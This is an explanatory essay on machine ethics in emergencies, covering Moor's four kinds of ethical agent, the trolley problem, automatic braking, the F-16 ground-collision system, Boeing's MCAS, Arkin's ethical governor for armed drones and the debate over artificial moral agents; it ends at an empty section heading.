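# Machine Moral Judgement in Emergencies: Ethics Modules for AI Controllers and the Case For and Against Them

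## What it means to give a machine moral judgement

A machine's controller is the hardware and software that turn sensor readings into the actions of a car, an aircraft, a robot or a weapon. An ethics module is a part of the controller that assesses whether the machine's possible actions are morally acceptable, and it can block an action, require one, or choose among several. Research on ethics modules belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy that studies how to build moral decision-making into machines. Much of the interest in it comes from emergencies, such as a crash that braking alone cannot prevent, an engine failure over a town, a disaster with more casualties than the medical teams can treat, or an armed robot with civilians close to its target. In these emergencies, lives depend on a decision that a person may be too slow to make.

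May the controller's own moral reasoning replace a person's decision in such a case? Under this arrangement, called substitution, the machine's moral choice takes effect without a person deciding the case. Substitution resembles two more familiar arrangements, one in which a machine advises a person, who then decides, and another in which it carries out a rule that people set beforehand.

### Advice, fixed rules and substitution

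Corti is a program that advises emergency phone operators. It listens to calls, uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack, and shows the result to the operator, who decides what to do. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) use Corti to distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their other example is a therapy dog in a care home. People train the dog to be safe and reliable around frail residents, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

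Time pressure can blur the distinction between advice and substitution. An operator with a minute to spare can weigh a warning against what the caller is saying, but a pilot with two seconds to reject a recommendation can do little except accept it. The advice then works much like substitution, even if the operating manual calls the system advisory.

Research prototypes usually follow rules fixed in advance. According to *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026), most existing approaches build in the ethics at design time, as fixed policies, an order of priorities or a single moral theory. One family of such rules is called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Its developers try to turn what people expect of a machine into statements precise enough to check, according to *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*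 (Scallan, 2026), a report from a machine ethics meeting in Manchester.

How much a rule leaves to the machine depends on its wording. "Brake when the obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance" leaves no moral question open, but "Minimise harm to people" leaves nearly all of them open, and a controller that follows the second rule is exercising substitution even though a person wrote it. Autili and colleagues draw a similar line using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's terms "hard ethics", for the limits that law and safety rules impose, and "soft ethics", for the choices that remain inside those limits. For a drone that monitors the environment, airspace rules are hard ethics, while balancing good data against the privacy of people below and the disturbance to wildlife is soft ethics. They want machines to negotiate the soft part while running, but present this as a research agenda, not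 something engineers can already do.

People may be justified in not letting a machine make a decision, even if it would choose well. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor notes that a robot might be perfectly competent to pick a woman's next meal, but she would still be justified in wanting to pick it herself. He also thinks that people are sometimes too biased or incompetent to be fair or efficient. His example is the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans, which he calls "dangerously incompetent". A machine that could track supplies and needs across a whole city would at some point have to decide whom to help first, and it might decide more fairly than the officials did.

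### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In this literature, an agent is any system that selects actions. Moor's typology, first published in 2006, sorts agents by the role ethics plays in what they do.

An *ethical impact agent* merely has effects that matter morally. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features, but does no moral reasoning of its own. One example is a device that warns pilots when an aircraft is too near the ground. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives another, a safe autopilot.

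An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and reasons with them, including when principles conflict. Moor could illustrate this only with fiction, but simple working examples now exist. The roboticist Alan Winfield built a small robot with a consequence engine, which simulates the outcome of each possible move. The robot used it to head off another robot that stood in for a person walking into danger. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning that its thoughts are about things in the world. Normal adults are full ethical agents, but Dennis and Fisher (2024) report in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that most experts think no existing computer system is one to any meaningful extent. They conclude that whoever develops or deploys an explicit ethical agent must make sure that its reasoning is ethical, since the machine cannot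 carry that duty.

Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought full agents were too ambitious a goal, and that engineers who built only implicit ones would be "content with too little". A car's automatic emergency brake is a good test of his claim about implicit agents, because it acts in an emergency without human approval and saves lives.

In automatic emergency braking, as the American road-safety regulator NHTSA describes it, sensors detect that the car is close to hitting a vehicle or pedestrian in front, and the system applies the brakes if the driver has not. The standard that NHTSA finalised in 2024 calls for automatic braking at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with the vehicle ahead is imminent, and at up to 45 when the sensors detect a pedestrian. NHTSA projected that this would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent at least 24,000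 injuries. The software has to recognise a shape, estimate whether a crash is coming and brake, none of which requires it to represent a duty, a right or the value of a life. People made the moral judgement earlier, when they decided that sparing a pedestrian is worth an abrupt stop and how certain the sensors must be before the car brakes.

The brake is therefore an implicit ethical agent, and a very useful one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make the same point with simpler devices. A lift door has a sensor that stops it from closing on people, and a lawn mower has a guard over its blades. They argue that if the aim is to stop machines from hurting people, the subject is safety, and the word "moral" only adds a false suggestion that the machine cares.

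This argument is convincing for the brake, but the brake has an easy task because its only protective action is to stop the car. Suppose instead that the car cannot stop in time but can steer, and a cyclist is riding in the next lane. Either people have ranked the possible collisions beforehand or the controller must rank them on the spot. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) raised the same difficulty for driverless trains. They observed that the trains of the time were "ethically oblivious" and asked whether an out-of-control train should take into account that there are five railway workers on one track and a child on the other.

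There is no sharp border between a brake and a machine that reasons about the cyclist. Moor (2007) concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Writers also disagree about which machines to call "artificial moral agents". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve the term for machines whose moral reasoning goes beyond safety and runs without a person's input at the time. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), machine ethicists who wrote a reply to them, also include implicitly ethical machines. A claim that moral machines already exist may therefore be true only under the wider usage.

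### The moral theories and the trolley problem

When a machine has to choose between harms, its designers need some account of what makes one choice better than another. Philosophers compare such accounts using the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track, and the driver can steer it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people who would steer the trolley would not push the bystander, even though one person dies to save five in both cases. Dennis and Fisher stress that populations do not agree on the correct answer in many of these cases.

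*Consequentialism* judges an action by its outcomes alone. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, counts everyone's welfare equally and favours the action with the best total. It appeals to programmers because a program can multiply the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or pain by its duration and probability, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest sum. If only the deaths count, the theory favours both steering and pushing.

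*Duty-based ethics*, or deontology, is associated above all with Immanuel Kant and holds that some acts are required or forbidden regardless of their overall consequences. A strict duty not to kill rules out pushing the bystander. Whether it also rules out steering depends on how the duty is worded, which a programmer would have to specify.

The principle of *double effect*, which comes from Catholic theology, is meant to explain why the two cases feel different. It allows a foreseen harm as a side effect of a good end but not as the means to it. In Dennis and Fisher's version, the agent must intend some good result and no bad one, no bad result may cause a good one, and the good must outweigh the bad overall. Steering can pass this test because the five would be just as safe if the branch line were empty, but pushing fails because it uses the bystander's body to stop the trolley.

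### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Dennis and Fisher define three ways to give a machine moral judgement. A top-down design encodes an ethical theory from philosophy and applies it to the decision at hand. A bottom-up design learns ethical behaviour from data. A hybrid design learns some of the information that an ethical theory needs, such as how good or bad each outcome is, and then applies the theory.

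A top-down module for a car about to crash might contain the written principle that the car must never steer towards a bystander. A bottom-up module might train on many thousands of human verdicts about described crashes and contain no written principle. A hybrid might use those verdicts to learn how bad people consider each kind of injury, and follow a written instruction to choose the least bad.

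The choice between top-down and bottom-up design affects how well anyone can inspect the resulting system. Engineers can often check a top-down system with long-established methods for checking ordinary programs. Dennis and Fisher note that purely bottom-up systems, like other machine learning, offer only probabilistic guarantees that rest on strong assumptions. But top-down rules tend to be rigid. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the criticism that some hybrids combine the rigidity of the rules with the opacity of the learning.

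Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, reverses the usual labels. He calls the training approach top-down and the rule-based approach bottom-up, so his own rule-following robot counts as bottom-up. Dennis and Fisher follow the standard usage, which matches the division in Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, as summarised in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

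### From Asimov's laws to language models

The first famous top-down design was the fictional set of three laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. The plots of the stories come from conflicts between these laws. Moor adds that the first law, applied thoroughly, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or to obstruct any human plan that carries some risk. Researchers still use the laws as a test code because they are short and already ranked.

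Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, but the field took shape in the 2000s. According to Allen and colleagues, the work presented at a 2005 symposium included a learning model based on duties that can give way to stronger ones, an attempt to mechanise the logic of obligation, a neural network for judging ethical decisions and a tool for analysing rules through cases. The field therefore included both top-down and bottom-up work from the start. Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited the

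volume *Machine Ethics* that grew out of the symposium with Michael Anderson, said the field's ultimate goal was to create autonomous ethical machines.

Wallach and Allen set a more modest standard, "functional morality", in *Moral Machines* (2009). A machine meets it if it monitors and regulates its behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect, whether or not it is conscious. Even by that standard, the field had achieved little. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach described machine morality as largely philosophical reflection "peppered with a few experiments".

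Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary prose, gave the bottom-up approach far more material. Delphi, an early system built to judge everyday situations, drew on 1.7 million annotations of moral judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). A model of this kind can give a moral verdict, with reasons, on a case that nobody wrote a rule for, which no earlier ethics module could do. But the old doubts remain. The bioethicist Larry Churchill, in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), warns that a machine with greatly improved ethical reasoning might still fail to recognise an ethical issue. In an emergency, a module that failed in this way would not apply its moral reasoning at all.

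### Whether ethical robots are in use

In a talk in June 2025, Winfield said there were "no real-world ethical robots" and that there would probably be none for some years. He meant explicit ethical agents working outside the laboratory, a category that excludes cars with automatic brakes.

The statement still appears to hold in December 2026. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), found that researchers generally test their prototypes in controlled environments, and that these are far from replacing human judgement in complex situations. The closest thing to a counterexample is an assistive robot for rehabilitation. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a separate subsystem enforced SLEEC rules on a real humanoid robot while it operated, and added negligible computing time. That was an experiment, though, and people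 had written the rules. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) still lists as a research gap the lack of unified, real-time ethical control that combines learned perception with human-readable rules. The research community also remains small. The first Manchester workshop had about five people in the room, its programme chair told Scallan, and participants at the third, in November 2026, were still discussing how to implement ethical reasoning at all.

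One reservation is that makers of vehicles and weapons seldom publish their control software, so an unannounced ethics module would be hard to detect from outside. Another is that Winfield's sentence refers to robots, whereas Moor counted software as well as hardware. A language model that declines a request because fulfilling it would harm someone comes close to Moor's description of an explicit ethical agent, and such models are in everyday use. However, when a model answers a moral question and a person then decides what to do, the model is giving advice.

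## Reasons for letting a machine decide in an emergency

The main argument for letting a machine decide in a person's place, rather than advise them, is that in some emergencies nobody has time to consider advice. Formosa and Ryan apply this argument to driverless cars in *Making Moral Machines* (2020). They say that in the last moments before a crash, the car has to choose for itself because there is no time to bring in a person. The argument has the following steps:

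1. Some emergencies leave a person no time to decide.
2. Some of those emergencies involve a moral choice, such as whose safety comes first.
3. Faced with such a choice, a machine that reasons morally would choose better than a person, and better than a machine without moral reasoning.
4. The machine should therefore make the choice.

Speed is a reason to automate the response to an emergency, but a fixed rule acts just as quickly as an ethics module. Supporters of ethics modules still have to show that reasoning on the spot does better than a rule people wrote in advance.

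### How long people need to take control

Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions but need the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They measure takeover time from the car's alert to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The average across 520 takeovers in earlier research was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 240 feet.

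Average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the danger is urgent and more slowly when another task absorbs them, and some take far longer than the average. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers give a mean of only 1.14 seconds. Results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, as Liang and colleagues point out, so no single figure describes an ordinary driver on an ordinary road. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator experiment in which 30 drivers took 3.12 seconds on average, and neither visibility nor the behaviour of the car in front made a significant difference.

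Cars sometimes alert drivers too late for most of them to do anything useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations that their automation could not handle. One car alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before drifting out of its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds.

All these studies measure when drivers start to respond, which may be well before they understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a study by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Other researchers found that drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds. Someone who grabs the wheel after 2.7 seconds has probably not weighed the cyclist against the passenger. These findings are good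 evidence for Formosa and Ryan's claim that a person in this position acts on instinct.

The evidence covers sudden crashes, but many emergencies are slower. Staff who sort casualties after a disaster often have less than a minute for each patient, but that is enough to apply a protocol they have learned. If a machine should take over this work, the reason is more likely to be too few staff than too little time. In a car, part of the delay comes from the automation itself, because the driver has to take back control. A driver who was already steering avoids that delay but still has little time to think about right and wrong.

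### Two automatic takeovers without moral reasoning

Fighter pilots sometimes cannot react to an emergency. The forces of hard manoeuvres can make a pilot black out or lose all sense of direction, and the pace of combat can keep a pilot focused on a target while the ground approaches. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, gives these reasons for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its page *Auto GCAS*. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. In both cases the software took the controls and the pilot survived.

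The system combines the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain. It continually calculates whether the aircraft could still clear the ground by pulling up, and when the margin has almost gone, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, requires the system to activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. Interrupting low flying or combat without cause would be dangerous, and pilots would soon want to switch the system off. Testers carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

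Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that could move the controls without a command from the pilots. The plane's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose when it was already high. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. A vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too steep while the pilots were flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose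 down.

The original version of MCAS used only one of the two vanes at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that vane gave a falsely high reading soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. The two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS was one cause among several, and the Lion Air investigators also criticised the maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the tail's electric motor, but first they had to recognise the problem amid several misleading alarms. Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing had not explained MCAS in its manuals for pilots.

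Neither system represented a duty or the value of a life, so moral reasoning cannot explain why one saved people and the other helped to kill them. The ground-collision system acted on better evidence, and only briefly, as a last resort. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could repeat its command indefinitely. Its mistakes were also more dangerous, because an unnecessary dive soon after take-off can destroy the aircraft, while an unnecessary pull-up usually spoils a manoeuvre.

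An ethics module in place of MCAS would have received the same false reading, and might well have concluded that lowering the nose would save everyone on board. A more cautious module might have treated the pilots' repeated resistance as evidence that something was wrong. But Boeing's revised MCAS achieves much of that caution by simpler means. It compares both vanes, stays inactive if they disagree, pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

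Like a car's automatic brake, the F-16's system has to act at once but faces no moral choice, because pulling up does not normally endanger anyone else. An aircraft that loses its engine over a town may face one, because steering away from one group of people may take it towards another. Formosa and Ryan name three kinds of case in which they think safety alone is not enough: when a machine could rescue someone but has no instruction to do so, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with another value. Their example of the third is a patient who refuses medicine, but in that case there is usually time to call a nurse. Emergencies that require a moral choice almost immediately mostly involve weighing one person's safety against another's.

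Even there, a fixed rule may be enough. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They call it a very simple explicit ethical agent. A car told only to "steer towards fewer people" would do the same thing without representing happiness. An ethics module would be worth adding only where the rule gave a bad answer or none.

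### Whether a machine would choose better than a person

In another of their cases, a car can hit a tree and kill its occupant, or carry on and kill a child. A human driver has no time to consider the moral issues, but a computer might. They argue that the machine could therefore act better than the driver, because it is better to consider these issues before making a life-and-death decision. This shows that a machine could have an advantage, but whether it does depends on how it weighs the two lives and on what it perceives, since deliberating would not help if it mistook the child for a plastic bag.

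The roboticist Ronald Arkin bases his argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* on what goes wrong when people fight. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is more certain of its target. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement, and it may have better sensors and combine information from more sources in the time available. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report any crimes it saw, which might deter them.

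Arkin adds that robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", a tendency under stress to fit new information into what one already believes. He cites it as a likely factor in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Machines do not feel stress, but they can miss contrary evidence for other reasons. On the Lion Air flight, the second vane was giving a much lower reading, but MCAS never used it.

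For evidence about people, Arkin turns to an anonymous survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10% said that they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The advocacy group Human Rights First published the answers to several questions about attitudes:

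| Answer in the 2006 survey | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
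| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |

The published figures differ in some details. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 44% of soldiers were willing to report such a killing or injury, and that 13% had damaged property unnecessarily. On any of these figures, misconduct was common enough that a machine could improve on it without being perfect.

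The survey has no data about machines, however, so it doesn't show how often a robot would mistake a farmer for a fighter. Arkin lists telling the two apart among the "daunting problems" that remained, along with turning the laws of war into rules a machine can use and making clear who is responsible. The survey also doesn't measure decisions made under extreme time pressure. Soldiers who approve of torture or would protect a guilty comrade might still do so after hours of reflection. To compare soldiers with robots fairly, researchers would need to count the wrongful injuries and deaths caused by each in similar engagements.

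The fair comparison for a robot is a well-trained soldier, because soldiers can improve too. After the 2006 survey and a similar one in 2007, a US commander in Iraq ordered ethics training, in which officers led discussions of film clips for 60 to 90 minutes. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 afterwards. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the anonymous answers made it impossible to follow individuals, so the training may not explain the whole change.

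The study also gives Arkin some support. The strongest predictor of misconduct was how much combat a soldier had experienced, and a robot does not carry rage from one battle into the next. But feelings can restrain people as well as provoke them. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom 80% had had the opportunity to fire at the enemy but only 15% had done so. Historians have disputed these figures. If the figures are even partly right, some of that restraint may have come from a reluctance to kill that a robot would lack.

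A robot with no ethics module would also have much of the advantage that Arkin describes. Because it feels no fear, it can follow a simple instruction to hold fire when in doubt and wait for better information. Arkin's design includes an ethical governor, which checks each proposed use of force against rules, but the survey cannot show how much the governor would help.

### The dispute over artificial moral agents

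Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that are said to have ethical reasoning skills, which would protect the public while academics studied the questions. Formosa and Ryan wrote *Making Moral Machines* largely as a reply.

One common argument for moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in such places without a moral role. They argue that if the possibility of harm were enough to require moral reasoning, even kettles and fridges would need it. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they deny that this is true of every machine. Their main example is a car that has no time to consult anyone.

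Supporters also argue that complex robots will behave in ways their programmers cannot predict, and so will need morals of their own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it can do no harm on a Go board. Robbins later suggested zones for driverless cars that would be closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous, and that a car inside a zone could still break down in front of another. The reply is sound, although closed zones would make emergency choices much rarer.

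Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the claim that machines would be better moral reasoners presupposes moral truths by which to judge them. People disagree, for example, about whether a car should drive off a cliff and kill its one passenger to save five people in another vehicle. They add that moral judgement may require emotions, which machines do not have. Formosa and Ryan respond that people make hard choices every day without agreeing on a theory, and that emotions may help human judgement without being essential to good judgement. They also argue that they can prefer a considered choice to an instinctive one without a theory of objective moral truth. That is correct, but they do need some standard for the result, because a considered choice can be terrible. Many people would accept saving more lives as a standard, though it would not settle every case.

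Another worry is that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose their own moral skills. Formosa and Ryan accept that this objection is serious for the care of children or the elderly. It is less serious for driving, because hardly anyone develops moral skills by deciding whom to hit in a crash.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's example of a car with a built-in breathalyser comes closer to a real emergency. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, and the car won't start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse of a machine. Formosa and Ryan think it counts in favour of moral machines, because a car that could judge the situation might let her go. Neither side considers a simpler solution, an emergency override that starts the car and records that someone used it. The woman would then make the decision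 herself, with more information about the danger than the car has.

The sharpest criticism of Formosa and Ryan comes from Sison and Redín (2021), who argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that a moral act must be voluntary, meaning that it originates in an agent who knows what they are doing and why. A machine receives its goal from outside and can only choose the means to it. They also use Aristotle's distinction between production, which aims at a separate result, and action, which is an end in itself. A chair is good if it is well made, whoever made it, but giving money to the poor is fully good only if the giver has the right intention and acts in the right way. They class everything a machine does as production, so in their view a machine can be useful or reliable but never morally good.

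If they are right, "artificial moral agent" is a misleading name, but a manufacturer would still have to decide which software to install. Buyers and regulators could still compare how much harm is caused by cars with an ethics module and cars with fixed rules, just as they compare brakes, without believing that either car is virtuous.

Their other objection, which matters more in practice, is that an emergency in which a machine must choose arises only because people decided to put the machine there. Legislators could ban such uses or require a person to approve the decision. Sison and Redín think rescues don't need a moral machine either, because a safety rule can forbid people to stand between the robot and the river, and engineers can build a separate robot for pulling people out. They see no gain in handing moral decisions to a quick machine that cannot take responsibility for them.

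This is a good answer to the claim of inevitability, but a law cannot give a driver more time. With half a second's warning, a person overseeing the car can do almost nothing about a crash. Legislators who want a human decision in such cases must therefore have people set the rule beforehand or keep the car off the road. Formosa and Ryan object to a ban because they expect driverless cars to save thousands of lives a year. If they are right, a ban would lead to more road deaths among the people it was meant to protect.

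In 2021, Sison and Redín pointed out that Uber and Lyft had sold their driverless-car operations and that forecasters were talking of a 30-year wait. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in several American cities in cars with no driver. Whether to deploy autonomous weapons is a more open question, and Formosa and Ryan themselves say that people may want to keep a human in the loop when a machine's purpose is to kill.

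## Rules that block or require an action

One way to set moral limits for a controller is to list what it must and must not do, and check each action against the list before the machine carries it out. The vocabulary for such lists comes from deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives five statuses an action can have: obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible and optional. For a driver, stopping at a red light is obligatory and driving through it is impermissible, or prohibited. Playing the radio is optional because it is both permissible (nothing prohibits it) and omissible (nothing requires it).

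Many duties have exceptions. A driver may pass a red light if a police officer waves her through. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) writes this as O*p* together with P(¬*p* | *q*), which means that *p* is obligatory, but it is permissible not to do *p* when *q* is true. A program that contains both statements also needs a way to decide which one prevails.

### Arkin's ethical governor

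In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype ethical governor for a simulated armed drone. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the drone's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes to fire, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It takes in what the sensors have identified on the ground, with a degree of certainty for each identification. It converts this evidence into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
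2. It retrieves the rules in force. Some prohibitions come from the laws of war. Other prohibitions, and all the obligations, come from the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when its forces may fire.
3. It checks the prohibitions. Every one must be false of the proposed strike, and a single true one blocks it.
4. It checks the obligations. At least one must be true, or the governor blocks the strike.
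5. It searches for the way of carrying out the strike that should do the least harm to civilians and buildings without breaking a prohibition. It then compares that harm with a table of how much is acceptable for a target of that importance.

If the governor blocks the strike, the drone resumes its mission. The planning software receives the rule that the strike would have broken, so that the drone or a human commander can choose another course.

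The fourth step is stricter than ordinary deontic logic, in which anything that is not prohibited is permissible. It does not let the drone kill just because no rule forbids it. However, the prototype obliged the drone to engage enemy convoys, a rule so broad that the fourth step blocks very little. The fifth step follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's stricter version of double effect, in which attackers must also work to reduce the civilian harm they foresee.

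For the demonstration, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan set the controller to propose firing at every enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop it. In one scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. Because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, a prohibition applies, and the governor blocks the strike at the third step. The result seems right, but the rule protects the place, not the funeral. It applies when the drone has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. If the soldiers had been burying their dead in an open field, this rule would not have protected them or any relatives standing beside them.

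In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition covers attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor searches for a strike it can allow. It rejects any strike that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers hospitals, and any that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great. It then finds and allows a strike that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

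The table that permits this strike ranks targets by military necessity, from 1 for the least important to 5 for the most:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
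| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The convoy has a necessity of 2, and the expected harm to the people in the taxi counts as low. At level 1, the governor would have blocked the same strike. At level 5, it could have allowed a strike that destroyed the apartment building, if it found nothing less harmful, although the prohibition would still have protected the hospital. The moral weighing therefore happens when people set the values in the table and draw the line between low and medium harm. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan call the values hypothetical. That is reasonable for a prototype, but it leaves the hardest question, how many civilian deaths destroying a convoy can justify, to whoever fills in the real numbers.

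A supporter can reply that commanders already make such comparisons, often without stating them. A written table has real advantages over a decision that exists only in one person's head. Officers and lawyers can argue over the table before a mission begins, and they can find out afterwards which rule blocked a strike. The design also requires two-key permission to change any rule that encodes the laws of war.

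A table covers only the factors in its columns, though. The governor searches over weapons, targeting patterns and firing positions, but not over time. If the convoy is moving and the taxi is parked, an officer might wait a few minutes for them to separate. The governor also judges each strike separately, a limitation that *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) attributes to ethical governors in general. Ten strikes that each do a low amount of harm would all pass, whatever the total. *Mechanical Conscience* proposes a running measure, called "mechanical guilt", of how far a machine has departed from acceptable behaviour.

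### If the machine cannot recognise a civilian

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan acknowledge that their design depends on a major assumption, which is that a machine can tell combatants from noncombatants in the confusion of battle and accurately estimate how certain each identification is. People set the required certainty before the mission. If an identification falls short of it, the drone may not fire, though it could manoeuvre to get a better view. The demonstration does not test the assumption, because the drone identifies the enemy correctly and with confidence in both scenarios.

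Uncertainty does little damage under this design because the governor holds fire when a classification is uncertain. Confident errors are more dangerous. Suppose the machine confidently classifies a wedding party as a group of enemy fighters. The governor then reasons from a false statement, though every later step works as designed. The guests count as targets, so their deaths do not count as civilian harm in the table, and the search looks for the position from which the drone is most likely to hit them. Civilians whom the sensors miss also add nothing to the expected harm. MCAS on the 737 MAX had a similar problem, in that the software acted as designed on a false reading.

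A higher threshold would prevent some of these mistakes only if the certainty figures are accurate, and it would also spare more real combatants. A system that reports 95% certainty but is right 70% of the time would pass a demanding threshold and still kill many civilians. Arkin answers that a robot with no need to protect itself can wait for better evidence, but this helps only when the robot can detect that it needs better evidence.

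Parts of the governor would still be useful without the assumption. A drone can use a map to check for hospitals, cemeteries and mission boundaries without judging who anyone is. A governor that enforced only prohibitions of this kind could stop some unlawful strikes that a person had ordered, but it could not safely replace the person who decides whether the people below are fighters.

### Rules with exceptions

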